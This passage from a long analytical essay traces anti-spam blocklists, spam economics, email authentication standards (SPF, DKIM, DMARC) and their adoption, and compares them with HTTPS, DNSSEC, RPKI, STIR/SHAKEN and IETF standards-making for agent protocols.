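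This method punishes everyone who uses a blocked server, and it gives a great deal of power to whoever keeps the list. MAPS gave administrators a chance to fix the problem before it listed them. Alan Brown ran a rival list, ORBS, from New Zealand. ORBS tested servers and listed open relays without warning, even if no spammer had ever used them, and its list included the Berkman Center.

Brown also listed servers that blocked his tests, whether or not they were open relays, and told a reporter that anyone who threatened ORBS would be "manually listed". According to Salon, MAPS put ORBS on its blocklist in 1999 after complaints about the tests, and ORBS then listed MAPS. Brown also listed two New Zealand providers, reportedly with no evidence that they ran open relays, and they sued. In May 2001 the High Court ordered him to remove one provider's servers from the list. ORBS was offline within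 about a week, and Brown would not say why.

Suing was often the only way to appeal a blocklisting, and the results were erratic. A timeline by the anti-spam group CAUCE records that an Australian firm sued a man in 2002 because his public complaints had led to its being blocklisted. In the United States, a bulk mailer called e360 Insight won $11.7 million in 2006 from Spamhaus, which was based in Britain and had stopped defending the case. Appeals had reduced the award to $3 by 2011.

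The law professor Lawrence Lessig objected to the whole arrangement. In Stanford CIS's *The Spam Wars* (1998), he predicted a conflict between "spam vigilantes" and the providers that resisted them. According to Post, Lessig argued that self-appointed enforcers should not decide basic questions about how the internet works, and that people should be able to disagree without being punished. Post replied that "activists" would be as fair a word as "vigilantes". He argued that nobody had to subscribe to a list, and he preferred letting people choose among many lists to making one collective decision.

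ORBS is a difficult case for Post's defence because competition among lists protected people who received mail much better than those who sent it. Subscribers could leave a list that blocked too much of the mail they wanted, but the administrators Brown had listed were not his subscribers and did not have that option. ORBS did reduce spam, so providers had reason to keep using it even while Brown used it to punish his critics.

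Closing relays did not end spam either. Hoffman notes that the amount of spam a typical user received rose significantly between his last two surveys, and concludes that spam volume is unrelated to the number of open relays. That conclusion is too strong, because spam might have grown even faster if the relays had stayed open. His figures still show that almost everyone can comply with a norm while the problem it was meant to solve gets worse.

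Spammers had moved from open relays to other insecure machines, and in 2003 to botnets, networks of home computers they had infected with viruses. When the US Federal Trade Commission wrote to operators of open relays that May, *News Article* (2003), a post to a mailing list for anti-spam researchers, asked whether open relays still mattered.

The relay norm weakened once enforcement stopped. Most lists devoted to open relays shut down after the problem seemed solved. In 2012 and 2013, Spamhaus had to list about 4,000 open relays again. Some administrators had opened their servers because they believed spammers no longer looked for relays. More often, a newly installed firewall or security appliance made outside mail look as if it came from inside the company, so the mail server relayed it.

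### What spam earned

Spammers kept finding new ways to send spam because it was profitable. One said in ABC News' *Spam Slayer* that he made $40,000 in an average month between 1997 and 2000, but much less later. Another said in ABC News' *Former Spammer* that he earned commissions of about 50% on drug sales and made $480,000 in his last year of spamming. Spammers who talk to reporters may not be typical, and they have reasons to exaggerate.

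*Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) measured the returns from spam directly. It studied Storm, a botnet whose operators sent instructions to infected computers through a layer of intermediate machines. The researchers ran some of these intermediate machines and changed the links in the spam that passed through them to point to a harmless copy of the spammers' online pharmacy. Anyone who tried to pay got an error message, and the researchers counted the attempt as a sale.

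Over 26 days, the botnet sent about 348 million of these pharmacy messages. Mail servers accepted about 83 million of them, 10,522 people visited the site, and 28 tried to buy something, or one for every 12.4 million messages sent. The orders were worth about $2,732, or $7.86 per million messages. At the time, hiring someone to send spam reportedly cost a little under $80 per million, so the campaign would have lost money for anyone who paid that price. The researchers suggest that Storm's operators were probably advertising their own business. They estimated that the whole botnet could earn about $3.5 million a year from pharmacy sales, but they extrapolated this from a single campaign with 28 orders.

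Blocking more messages does little to discourage a sender whose costs are that low. If a better filter stops nine-tenths of the messages that used to get through, a botnet can send ten times as many. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues therefore looked for parts of the business that spammers would find harder to replace. They followed hundreds of millions of links from spam, identified the servers and domain names behind the shops, and placed more than a hundred orders to see which banks took the payments. Three banks handled payments for over 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study.

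A spammer can replace a blocked domain name in minutes for a few dollars, but finding a new bank willing to accept card payments for counterfeit drugs takes days or weeks, and the bank may demand a large deposit. In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) studied what happened when brand owners made test purchases and complained to the card networks. The networks could fine the banks, so the banks closed merchant accounts, and several sellers of counterfeit software struggled to take payments at all. Pharmacies coped better, partly by screening customers to catch test buyers. A seller who takes payment in a digital token doesn't need a merchant account, although the token's issuer may be able to freeze the money.

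In *The Economics of Spam*, Rao and Reiley (2012) estimated that spam cost American companies and consumers almost $20 billion a year, mostly in wasted time and spending on protection. They put the worldwide revenue of spammers and the merchants they advertised at about $200 million, which means about $100 of harm for each dollar of revenue. Both totals are rough, but the ratio would have to be wrong by a factor of 100 for the revenue to equal the harm.

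### Charging senders in computing time

A very small charge would have made the Storm campaign unprofitable. At a thousandth of a cent per message, a million messages would cost $10, more than the $7.86 they brought in. Long before this evidence existed, a columnist had proposed "electronic stamps" that users would buy to send email. Washington Technology reported the proposal in 1994 and noted that a charge could also shut out people who weren't trying to make money.

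*Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail* (Dwork and Naor, 1992) had already suggested requiring senders to use computing time instead of money. No money changes hands, so the system needs neither banks nor accounts. In 1997 Adam Back released a version called hashcash. The sender's computer combines the recipient's address, the date and a trial number, and puts them through a hash function, which turns any text into a string of bits that nobody can predict without doing the calculation. The computer tries new numbers until the result begins with k zeros. This takes 2^k attempts on average, or about a million for k = 20, while the recipient can check the answer with a single calculation. Because the hashed text includes the address and date, the sender can't reuse the solution for someone else.

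A puzzle that takes a computer a second to solve is no trouble for a person who sends thirty messages a day. Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, estimated how hard the puzzle would have to be to stop a spammer. They based one estimate on the cost of computers and the profits of spam, and another on the number of machines that spammers had hijacked. The two estimates were similar.

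Round numbers can illustrate the second calculation. A computer that must spend t seconds solving a puzzle for each message can send at most 86,400/t messages a day, because a day has 86,400 seconds. If spammers control a million hijacked computers and each puzzle takes 10 seconds, they can still send 8.6 billion messages a day. Cutting that to 86 million requires a puzzle that takes 1,000 seconds. Every legitimate sender with a computer of the same speed is then limited to 86 messages a day, and a club that writes to 5,000 members needs 58 days of computing for one newsletter.

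Laurie and Clayton examined customers' sending patterns at a large internet provider. They found that puzzles hard enough to stop spam would also have kept a significant number of legitimate senders from sending mail as usual. The main difficulty was hijacked computers, because spammers could profit from computing done on other people's machines. In *Proof of Work Can Work*, Liu and Camp (2006) replied that receivers could give easier puzzles to senders with good records. This may well work, but it requires receivers to tell good senders from bad ones reliably, and a receiver that can do this already has much of what it needs to filter spam.

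### The CAN-SPAM Act

Congress passed the CAN-SPAM Act almost unanimously in 2003. It remains the only major federal law on email spam in the United States, according to *Spam Policy and the Myth of the Ungovernable Internet* in Issues in Science and Technology. The act requires commercial senders to honour opt-out requests and bans false sender information and misleading subject lines. It also overrode most state laws on spam, including a Californian law due to take effect in January 2004 that would have required senders to get permission first. Regulators and internet providers can sue under the act, but ordinary recipients cannot.

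Spam did not noticeably decline afterwards. In 2004 Datamation cited an estimate by the security firm MessageLabs that spam made up more than 80% of the world's email. The law may still have had some effect, since botnets were spreading at the same time and nobody knows how much spam there would have been without it. But many spammers operated abroad or hid behind infected computers, and lawsuits were little threat to people nobody could identify.

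The law probably had more effect on who sent spam. Identifiable companies had good reason to add a working unsubscribe link, while senders unwilling to comply had more reason to hide. Brunton argues in *Spam* that new laws and better filters together pushed spammers into building automated criminal networks after 2003.

### Filtering moves to a few large providers

Email users and operators also began to filter messages by content as well as by sender. In 2002 the programmer Paul Graham popularised filters that learn from examples of spam and wanted mail. Suppose a word appears in 20% of spam and 1% of wanted mail, and half of all mail is spam. A message with that word then has a 0.20/(0.20 + 0.01), or about 95%, chance of being spam. A filter combines many such clues and can learn new ones as spammers change their wording.

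These filters need many examples of both spam and wanted mail. Brunton describes how researchers struggled to find wanted mail because it is private. Some used their own inboxes. Others used hundreds of thousands of messages from the bankrupt energy company Enron that a government investigation had released. But they often couldn't tell whether a stock tip or a bulk religious message was spam without knowing how the sender and recipient were connected.

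Large mailbox providers have plenty of data for detecting spam. They see the same message arrive in thousands of accounts, know which senders each user replies to, and learn from every click on a "report spam" button. A company that runs its own mail server has far less data and must pay someone to keep up with spammers' new tricks. Many companies therefore moved their mail to bigger providers. *Who's Got Your Mail?* (Liu et al., 2021) found that Google and Microsoft had become the dominant mail hosts for the organisations it studied, and that their share had grown since 2017.

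A few companies became the main judges of acceptable mail and later used that position to press bulk senders to adopt the authentication standards SPF, DKIM and DMARC. They keep most of their filtering rules secret because spammers could use them to avoid detection. A sender whose mail goes to a spam folder may get no notice and often cannot find out which rule it broke, whereas an administrator whose server was on a public blocklist could look up the listing.

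Spam still makes up an estimated 45.6% of the hundreds of billions of emails sent each day, according to *Spam and Online Fraud*, a textbook chapter that also cites figures from 2024. The estimate for 2004 was 80%, but different companies produced the two estimates and may have counted differently.

Very little spam reaches people who use a large email provider. *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* (Google, 2023) reported that Gmail blocks nearly 15 billion unwanted messages a day and more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. If both figures are right, fewer than about 15 million such messages reach Gmail users each day. But Google can only count the spam that it or its users recognise, and the figures don't include legitimate mail that Gmail blocks by mistake.

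## How authentication standards spread or stalled

Mailbox providers can judge senders by their past behavior only if they know who sent each message, but SMTP gives them no way to check the "From" line. Engineers responded with three standards: SPF (Sender Policy Framework) in 2003, DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) in 2007, and DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) in 2012. All three use the domain name system (DNS), the internet's public directory, where the owner of a domain such as example.com can publish short text records.

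### A forged invoice

Suppose the data seller owns the domain portdata.example. A fraudster emails the freight company an invoice that appears to come from billing@portdata.example but gives his own bank account. His email has two sender addresses. The recipient sees the one in the "From" line. The mail servers exchange the other, the envelope address, and use it to return mail they can't deliver.

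SPF checks the envelope address. The data seller has published a list of the servers that may send its mail, and the freight company's server checks whether the connecting server is on the list. If the fraudster uses portdata.example in the envelope, the check fails. But he can use his own domain there, such as fraud.example, and publish an SPF record that authorizes his server. The check then passes, and the recipient still sees the data seller's name.

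With DKIM, the sending server signs the body of the message and some of its headers with a private key, and names the domain that takes responsibility for the message. The receiving server fetches the matching public key from that domain's DNS records and checks the signature. The fraudster can't sign as portdata.example without its private key, but he can leave the invoice unsigned, as some honest senders do, or validly sign it as fraud.example.

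DMARC connects these checks to the address the recipient sees. A message passes if SPF or DKIM passes for a domain that matches the one in the "From" line. By default, a subdomain such as news.portdata.example counts as a match. The forged invoice passed both SPF and DKIM, but it fails DMARC because fraud.example doesn't match portdata.example.

The freight company's server then looks up the data seller's policy for mail that fails. "None" means the seller states no preference, "quarantine" means the message should be treated as suspicious, which usually sends it to the spam folder, and "reject" means the server should refuse it. The receiving server still makes the final decision. Domain owners can also ask for regular reports on mail sent in their name.

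### Voluntary adoption

These standards faced the tipping-point problem that Ozment and Schechter had described. *Towards the Adoption of Anti-spoofing Protocols* (2017) found DMARC adoption stuck at 4.6% and argued that it needed outside incentives. One suggestion was that policymakers or large email providers require banks and government agencies to use it.

Czybik, Horlboge and Rieck (2025), in *Lazy Gatekeepers*, collected earlier measurements of the million most popular domains and added their own from May 2023.

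| Year | Domains with SPF | Domains with DMARC |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 36.7% | 0.5% |
| 2015 | 42.2% | 1.0% |
| 2018 | 49.2% | 5.1% |
| 2022 | 54.1% | 11.9% |
| 2023 | 60.2% | 22.6% |

The 2023 figures are based on a different ranking of popular domains from the others, which may account for part of the last increase.

Many of the SPF records gave little protection. In a larger sample of 12.8 million domains, Czybik and colleagues found that about a third of those with SPF authorized more than 100,000 network addresses to send their mail, usually because the owner had authorized every server belonging to a large hosting or email company. A fraudster who can send from one of those servers may then pass SPF, and therefore DMARC, in the owner's name. Thirty-nine domains explicitly authorized every address on the internet.

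The researchers also emailed 111,951 domain operators whose records contained errors, explaining each problem and how to fix it. Two weeks later, the number of faulty records had fallen by 3.3%.

Adoption was much faster where an authority could require it. In 2017 the US government directed its civilian agencies to adopt all three standards within a year and to move to a DMARC policy of "reject". According to *The Coverage Gap* (2026), DMARC adoption among these agencies rose from about 14% to over 91% in eighteen months, and later passed 99%. Unlike most domain owners, these agencies had a common superior and a deadline.

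### Yahoo and the mailing lists

In April 2014 Yahoo published a policy of "reject" for yahoo.com, the domain its users had for personal mail. This made it harder to forge mail from Yahoo users, but it also blocked a lot of mail they had actually written.

Most of the trouble came from mailing lists. When a Yahoo user posts to a gardening club's list, the list's server sends a copy to every subscriber. The envelope has the list's domain, so SPF passes for the list and not for yahoo.com. Many lists also add a tag to the subject line or a footer to the message, which invalidates Yahoo's DKIM signature. The "From" line still shows the Yahoo user's address, so DMARC fails, and any server that follows Yahoo's policy rejects the message.

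A person who ran several small community mailing lists wrote in *DMARC from the perspective of the listadmin* (2014) that about a third of the addresses on almost all of them had started bouncing mail from Yahoo users. The problem would have been much worse if Gmail had been following Yahoo's policy, which it didn't seem to be at the time. List software often assumes that an address that keeps refusing mail is dead and removes it, so a subscriber at another provider could be dropped from a list because Yahoo users had posted to it.

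*Yahoo Addresses a Security Problem by Breaking Every Mailing List* (Levine, 2014) advised list owners to suspend posting from Yahoo addresses and to tell Yahoo users to get an account elsewhere. Some administrators assumed Yahoo had made a technical error. Crocker (2014) replied in *Yahoo DMARC breakage* that it was "an informed corporate choice". He said Yahoo had helped develop DMARC, and he believed the company fully understood the effects.

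Yahoo changed one DNS record without needing anyone's agreement. The change reduced forgeries for Yahoo but left volunteers who ran mailing lists to deal with much of the disruption. They adapted because they couldn't make Yahoo reverse it. Their software now commonly replaces the author's address in the "From" line with the list's own, or rewrites it into a form that the list can forward.

*Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2026), the current text of the standard, tells domains not to publish a "reject" policy if their users might post to mailing lists, and forbids receivers to refuse a message solely because of that policy. Herr and Levine concede that few receivers make allowances for mailing lists and that this advice is unlikely to change that. Engineers have spent a decade on methods that would let lists leave the "From" line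 unchanged, but none has come into wide use.

### The requirements of 2024 and 2025

In October 2023, Google and Yahoo announced that bulk senders would have to authenticate their mail. Google's announcement, *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* (Kumaran, 2023), set the threshold at 5,000 messages a day to Gmail addresses, starting in February 2024. Yahoo refused to give a number, according to a quotation published by DMARCguard, a vendor of DMARC services, though reports often attribute Google's threshold to Yahoo as well.

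Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* requires a bulk sender to use both SPF and DKIM, publish a DMARC policy of at least "none", and ensure that at least one of the two checks matches the "From" line. Marketing mail must offer one-click unsubscribing. The sender should keep the share of messages that users report as spam below 0.1% and never let it reach 0.3%. Mail from all of a domain's subdomains counts towards the 5,000-message threshold, and a sender that reaches it once remains a bulk sender permanently. The rules cover mail to personal Gmail accounts, but not to accounts that Google hosts for companies.

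The rules exempt forwarded mail and mailing lists from having to match the "From" line, which avoids repeating the worst of the damage Yahoo's policy caused.

Google enforced the rules gradually. *Effects of the Yahoo and Google Changes* (2025), by the email delivery consultancy Word to the Wise, reports that the original deadline slipped after firms that send mail for others explained how hard it would be to meet. At first, many senders that broke the rules received temporary error codes. Gmail stepped up enforcement from November 2025, with both temporary and permanent rejections. *From Matrix to Metrics* (Länge, Ballreich and colleagues, 2026) reports that Microsoft had joined Google and Yahoo in May 2025. Microsoft also accepts a policy of "none", though it recommends "reject".

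Specialists had been recommending most of these practices for years, but Word to the Wise says they remained "aspirational" for as long as mail was delivered without them. The threshold model of adoption predicts this. Berezin's figures in *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail* give an idea of how much a sender could lose. In July 2026 Google handled incoming mail for 21.8% of the popular domains that receive mail, and Microsoft for 16.8%. These are shares of domains rather than mailboxes, and they leave out most personal accounts because all of Gmail's users share one domain. Even so, few companies that depend on email could do without either provider's users.

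The best-known results come from Google. Neil Kumaran, who manages Gmail's security products, gave them to the journalist Davey Winder before an industry meeting in October 2024. mundo1phone's *Google Confirms New Gmail Security Boost For 2.5 Billion Users* (2024), a repost of Winder's article, reports that Gmail users received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages, senders sent 265 billion fewer of them in 2024, and 50% more bulk senders were following best practices. Validity's *Yahoo's Take on Key Email Developments in 2024* reports that the use of authentication at Yahoo rose 70%.

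If the drop of 265 billion unauthenticated messages was a 65% reduction, the earlier total was about 408 billion, and senders still sent about 143 billion. Google had already required some form of authentication from all senders in 2022, and Kumaran credits that rule with a 75% fall. The 65% reduction therefore probably followed a large earlier one.

Neither figure measures abuse. The count of unauthenticated mail falls equally when a publisher starts signing a newsletter and when a fraudster gives up sending a forgery. Google has not said how much of the decline came from each. Spammers who start signing their messages also lower the count.

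### Publishing a policy without enforcing it

Independent measurements show that many more domains now publish a DMARC policy. Berezin finds that the share among the million most popular domains rose from 22.6% in May 2023 to about 46% in July 2026, with a visible step up in 2024. *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*, from another vendor, Valimail, reports that 2.5 million domains published new authentication or DMARC records in the first sixty days of 2024. DMARC was already growing quickly before the announcement, so the new requirements can't account for the whole increase, but the timing suggests they caused a good part of it.

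Far fewer domains enforce their policies, which here means asking receivers to quarantine or reject mail that fails authentication. The measurements below use different lists of domains and slightly different definitions of enforcement.

| Study | Domains examined | Date | Publish a policy | Enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Länge and colleagues | Top 100,000 | April 2025 | 55.6% | 25.8% |
| EasyDMARC | Top 1.8 million | Early 2026 | 52.1% | 22.9% |
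| Berezin | Top million | July 2026 | 45.8% | 21.5% |

EasyDMARC sells DMARC services, but its results (2026) are close to the academic ones. Less popular domains are much less likely to publish or enforce a policy. DMARCguard cites a study of 73.3 million domains by the security company Red Sift, which found that 14.9% published a policy and 2.5% had set it to "reject". Even organisations with something worth protecting do not always enforce a policy. *Exposure and remediation in the French maritime sector* (2026) examined 129 organisations and found that 60% had no enforced policy, so a fraudster could forge an invoice in their names.

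Google, Yahoo and Microsoft require only that a DMARC policy exist, and many senders did no more than publish one. The most common DMARC record in Berezin's data consists of a version number and the policy "none", with no address for reports. More than 58,000 domains publish exactly this record, and another 32,682 publish it without the final semicolon. The record doesn't protect a domain from forged mail, and it gives the domain's owner no reports on who is sending it.

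Some domains that start with "none" intend to go further. The recommended approach is to publish "none" first, collect reports for several months, find any forgotten servers that send genuine mail without authentication, and only then enforce. Länge and colleagues checked 100,000 domains every day for eight months to see whether domains did this. At the start, 19,625 of them asked for reports but didn't consistently enforce anything. By the end, about 11% of those had moved to a policy that would at least send all forged mail to spam, and still asked for reports. Nearly nine-tenths of all domains in the study never changed their configuration. Berezin found that, among domains with a policy, the share that enforced it fell by 0.44 percentage points in the 30 days before his July snapshot.

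Domain owners have good reason to hesitate over enforcement. A company that enforces its policy too early may lose its own invoices and password resets, and its staff have to deal with the complaints. If it never enforces the policy, most of the harm falls on the people who receive forged invoices. When the same mismatch discouraged domain owners from publishing policies, large providers overcame it by threatening to refuse mail, but they have made no such threat over enforcement.

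### Spammers authenticate too

Anyone can buy a domain, publish an SPF record, sign mail with DKIM and set a strict DMARC policy. DMARC doesn't cover lookalike domains, so a fraudster who registers port-data.example can pass all three checks while posing as portdata.example. It also doesn't check the display name, the part of the "From" line that might show "Port Data Billing" next to an unrelated address.

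Herr and Levine state that a pass shows only that the domain's owner authorized the use of its name, not whether the message is safe or wanted. They tell receivers to keep their other defences against abuse.

A rough calculation suggests that spammers authenticate a lot of their mail. DMARCguard cites a figure from Cloudflare, which processes email for companies, that 88.99% of messages passed DMARC in early 2026, so about 11% didn't. Some estimates put spam at 45.6% of all email. If the same were true of Cloudflare's mail, at least 34.6% of that mail would have been spam that passed, even if every message that didn't pass was spam. Cloudflare's customers may well receive a different share of spam, but if it is more than about 11% of their mail, some of it must have passed.

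Authentication still helps because it lets a receiver keep a record of each domain's behaviour. Without it, complaints about a forged newsletter might count against the company whose name the forger used. Google can calculate a complaint rate for each authenticated domain and penalise the right one. A bulk sender whose rate exceeds 0.3% loses access to Google's help with delivery problems until the rate has stayed below that level for seven days in a row. Authentication therefore makes it easier to enforce the rule that senders shouldn't annoy their recipients, which is much closer to a norm than the technical requirements are.

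A spammer can abandon a domain with a bad record and buy another, so providers are also wary of new domains. Google gives new bulk-sending domains less time to comply with its rules than it gave established senders, and it advises senders to increase their volume gradually. An honest company with a new domain has to wait just as a spammer does, much as newcomers in Friedman and Resnick's model have to accept worse treatment at first.

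Gmail also continued to rely heavily on filtering messages by their content. Wen (2024), in *Email scams surge over the holiday*, reports that a new language model trained on spam and phishing let Gmail block 20% more spam. Users reported 35% fewer scams in the first month of that holiday season than a year earlier, which Google attributes to new security features. The sender requirements also took effect during that year, so the 35% figure doesn't show how much the features or the requirements contributed.

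### Four other standards

The history of DMARC suggests that a security standard spreads when the party that does the work of adopting it also gets most of the benefit, or when somebody whose cooperation that party needs insists on it. We can test this against four other standards, which let one party prove a claim about a website, a domain name, a network route and a phone call, respectively.

HTTPS encrypts a connection to a website and lets the browser check that it has reached the right domain. Site owners usually had to buy the certificates it needs until late 2015, when the nonprofit Let's Encrypt began issuing them free and automatically. Browser makers then pressured the remaining sites. From July 2018, Google's Chrome labelled every page without HTTPS "Not secure". The share of pages that Chrome users loaded over HTTPS rose from between 30% and 45% in 2015 to between 95% and 99%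 around 2020, and has stayed there. As with email, a scammer can get a certificate for a fake shop as easily as an honest merchant can for a real one.

DNSSEC adds signatures to DNS records, so that an attacker can't substitute false ones. SPF, DKIM and DMARC would all be safer with it, since a forger who could alter the data seller's DNS records could authorize his own server. But domain owners have to manage the keys, and a mistake makes the domain unreachable for customers of internet providers that check signatures. Providers can avoid the resulting complaints by not checking. In January 2012, an error at NASA made its website unreachable for customers of Comcast, an American provider that had just started checking, and some of them accused Comcast of blocking the site.

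No large browser or mailbox provider requires DNSSEC for ordinary websites or mail, and HTTPS already protects visitors from most of the attacks DNSSEC would prevent. About 4% of .com names had it in 2024. PowerDMARC, another vendor, found it on 18.0% of several hundred American domains, but the sample was small and far from typical, since nearly 96% of those domains also published DMARC policies. The rate is above half in the Netherlands, where the national registry gave discounts for signed names, so subsidies can work where nobody can require adoption.

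STIR/SHAKEN is a pair of standards for authenticating the number a caller displays. The caller's phone company signs the call and states how sure it is that the caller may use that number. The company pays for this, while most of the benefit goes to people who would otherwise answer fraudulent calls, many of them customers of other companies. In 2019 Congress passed a law requiring the use of the standards, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) gave large companies until June 2021 to apply them in the parts of their networks that run on internet technology.

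Only about 40% of American calls still had a signature when they reached the recipient's phone company in 2024, according to TransNexus, which sells call-authentication software. One reason is that older telephone equipment can't carry the signature, so a call routed through that equipment arrives unsigned even if the company that made the call did everything the law required.

Phone companies can also sign false claims. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received calls that used an AI-generated imitation of President Biden's voice and appeared to come from a local political figure's number. Lingo Telecom, which put the calls on the network, had signed them with the highest level of confidence, although the caller had no right to the number. The company later agreed to pay the FCC $1 million.

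RPKI (Resource Public Key Infrastructure) protects the routes that traffic takes between networks. Each network announces to its neighbours which blocks of internet addresses they can reach through it, and nothing in the original system stops it from announcing another network's blocks. In 2008 Pakistan's national telecom company tried to block YouTube inside the country, but its false announcement spread and took the site offline for much of the world. With RPKI, the holder of a block publishes a signed record naming the network that may announce it. Other networks can then discard announcements that contradict the record, a practice called route origin validation. By May 2024, these records covered more than half of IPv4 routes, the older and more widely used kind, according to a monitor run by NIST, the US standards agency.

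| Standard | Who pays | Who benefits | Who can compel | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DMARC | Domain owners | Recipients of mail, and owners whose names forgers use | Large mailbox providers | 45.8% of the top million domains publish a policy; 21.5% enforce one (July 2026) |
| HTTPS | Website owners, though certificates are now free | Visitors and website owners | Browser makers | 95% to 99% of pages loaded in Chrome (since about 2020) |
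| DNSSEC | Domain owners and internet providers | Internet users, but HTTPS already protects them from most attacks | Almost nobody, outside governments | About 4% of .com names (2024) |
| RPKI | Address holders and the networks that filter | Address holders and their users | Nobody, in most cases | More than half of IPv4 routes have a record (May 2024) |
| STIR/SHAKEN | Phone companies | People who receive calls | Regulators | About 40% of US calls arrive signed (2024) |

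The percentages measure different things, so they can't be ranked directly. HTTPS looks stronger because its figure counts page loads, and a few very popular sites account for a large share of those. DMARC also looks stronger when messages are counted, as in Cloudflare's 89% figure.

HTTPS and DNSSEC fit the explanation well. HTTPS was cheap for website owners and browser makers insisted on it, but DNSSEC was awkward to use and nobody made owners of .com domains adopt it. STIR/SHAKEN fits less well, because a legal requirement led to less adoption than browser makers achieved with a warning label. This may be because browser makers can observe more than regulators can. Chrome handles every page its users load and can warn about each one, and Gmail can similarly refuse an unsigned message on arrival. A regulator doesn't handle the calls, so it has to investigate afterward, and the signature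 may have been lost along the way without anybody breaking the rules.

### Why networks signed their routes

RPKI fits the explanation worst. Networks that filter routes discard only announcements that contradict a signed record. They accept announcements with no record, because nearly half of routes still have none and refusing them would cut off much of the internet. An address holder that signs nothing therefore loses no traffic. Adoption in bulk email depended on a gatekeeper's threat to refuse unsigned mail, but such a threat can't explain why more than half of routes now have signed records.

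The threshold model leaves out the protection that signing can give to the signer. Suppose an address holder has a probability p each year of losing its traffic to a false announcement, that such an incident would cost it L, and that signing would prevent a fraction f of the loss because that share of its traffic crosses networks that filter. Signing is worthwhile if

p × L × f > c,

where c is its annual cost. If p is 1%, L is $100,000 and f is 0.6, signing is worth $600 a year. Address holders can usually create a record through their regional registry's website, and the registry can manage the keys for them. For a simple network that may take less than an hour.

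The fraction f also rose quickly once a few companies acted. AT&T began to discard invalid routes from its peers in 2019, and most of the other very large carriers followed. So much traffic crosses these carriers that their filtering protects many networks that don't filter. It also made signing more valuable to everyone else, although the carriers didn't require it.

DNSSEC has almost the same structure as RPKI. Some large operators check signatures but accept domains that have none. Google's public DNS service has worked this way since 2013, and by the mid-2020s about a third of the world's internet users had a provider or service that checked signatures. Gatekeepers therefore can't explain why RPKI did so much better, but the other terms in the formula can. HTTPS already prevents most of the loss that a forged DNS record would cause, so L is small for a typical website, while c includes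 the risk of taking the site offline by mistake. By contrast, a network has few defences besides RPKI when somebody else announces its addresses.

Adoption figures also depend on how many people have to decide. Fewer than 100,000 networks announce routes on the internet, and some of the large ones announce thousands each, whereas .com alone has more than 150 million names. A few hundred willing engineers can raise RPKI coverage substantially, so coverage of half the routes is a weaker sign of general acceptance than coverage of half of all domains would be.

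This account was put together after the outcome was known, and nobody has measured p, L or c across the networks that signed. But it does explain why some senders adopt stricter DMARC policies than others, which gatekeepers' requirements alone don't explain. A bank whose customers receive forged mail every day has a large L of its own, and may enforce a strict policy without being required to. A small freight company that has never seen a forgery in its name will probably publish a policy of "none", because Gmail requires nothing stricter.

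## How standards bodies decide, from email to agents

Companies can adopt a standard only after someone has written it and rival designers have agreed on one version. Engineers have been trying to do both for agents since 2025 at the IETF, which also handled SPF, DKIM and DMARC. MCP and A2A are developing faster at the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects.

### From a draft to a published standard

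The IETF has no members. Anyone may join its mailing lists, speak at its meetings and post an Internet-Draft, a proposal that lapses after six months unless its author updates it. Posting a draft commits the IETF to nothing. In July 2025, for example, a draft for an "agent://" protocol came up at DISPATCH, a session that decides where new proposals should go. The session recommended more discussion at a BoF ("birds of a feather"), a public meeting about possible new work.

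Organisers apply to hold a BoF about two months ahead, and the area directors, who each oversee a field such as security or routing, can reject the application. Some BoFs are held only to explore a problem, and others to discuss whether the IETF should form a working group. For the second kind, the organisers bring a draft charter that sets out what the group would produce and what would be outside its scope.

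The steering group, made up mainly of the area directors, reviews the charter, and any one of them can block it until the others resolve the objection. The public can then comment before the steering group decides. Once chartered, a working group turns drafts into a specification. Its chairs call for final objections, the whole IETF then has at least two more weeks to object, and the steering group reviews the result. If it approves, the text appears as a numbered RFC (Request for Comments), usually as a Proposed Standard, though nobody is obliged to use it.

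Working groups decide by rough consensus, which Pete Resnick explains in *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (RFC 7282, 2014). The chairs must make sure the group has addressed every objection, but the group need not accommodate them all. Suppose a hundred engineers favour a design and five object that an attacker could reuse its signatures. The group does not have rough consensus until somebody answers that objection. If somebody shows that a timestamp already prevents the attack, the chairs can declare rough consensus even if the five still dislike the design.

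Resnick adds that five people in favour and a hundred against might also be rough consensus, if the hundred gave no reason the group had not already considered. Counting hands would favour whichever company sent the most employees, a mild version of the Sybil attack. Meetings use hums and shows of hands, but Resnick wants chairs to use them to identify objections rather than to decide the question.

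### Committees, markets and delay

Companies can also skip the committee and release their own designs, hoping that others will follow. *Coordination through Committees and Markets* (Farrell and Saloner, 1988) compares the two approaches in cases where each company would rather have a common standard than none, but wants its own design to be chosen.

A simplified version has two companies, each with its own protocol for agents. A company earns 3 if both adopt its design, 2 if both adopt the other's, and nothing if they remain incompatible. Payoffs lose 10% of their value with each round of delay. In the committee, each company either insists or concedes in each round, and if both concede, they toss a coin. In the market, each either commits to its own design or waits. If only one commits, the other follows, but if both commit at once, their products are permanently incompatible.

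Neither company knows what the other will do, so assume both choose at random with the same probabilities. In the committee, let q be the chance that a company concedes in a given round, and V the value of being in the game at the start of a round. Conceding is worth 2 + q/2, and insisting is worth 3q + 0.9(1 − q)V. A company chooses at random only if both options are worth the same, in which case each is worth V. This gives q ≈ 0.19 and V ≈ 2.09. The companies always agree eventually, after about three rounds on average.

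In the market, let m be the chance that a company commits in a given round, and let V be its expected payoff at the start of that round. Committing is worth 3(1 − m), and waiting is worth 2m + 0.9(1 − m)V. Setting both equal to V gives m ≈ 0.42 and V ≈ 1.75. The companies settle in about one and a half rounds on average, but 26% of the time they settle on two incompatible protocols.

Farrell and Saloner get the same ranking from their fuller model. The committee is slower but produces a common standard more often, which is worth the delay. They find that a mixture in which companies negotiate but can also commit in the market if the talks drag on works better still.

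Larger stakes make the committee much slower. Suppose the winner earns 4 and the loser 1, leaving the total unchanged. The chance of conceding in a given round drops to about 3%, and agreement takes about fifteen rounds. The committee is then worth 1.05 to each company, barely more than the market's 0.97.

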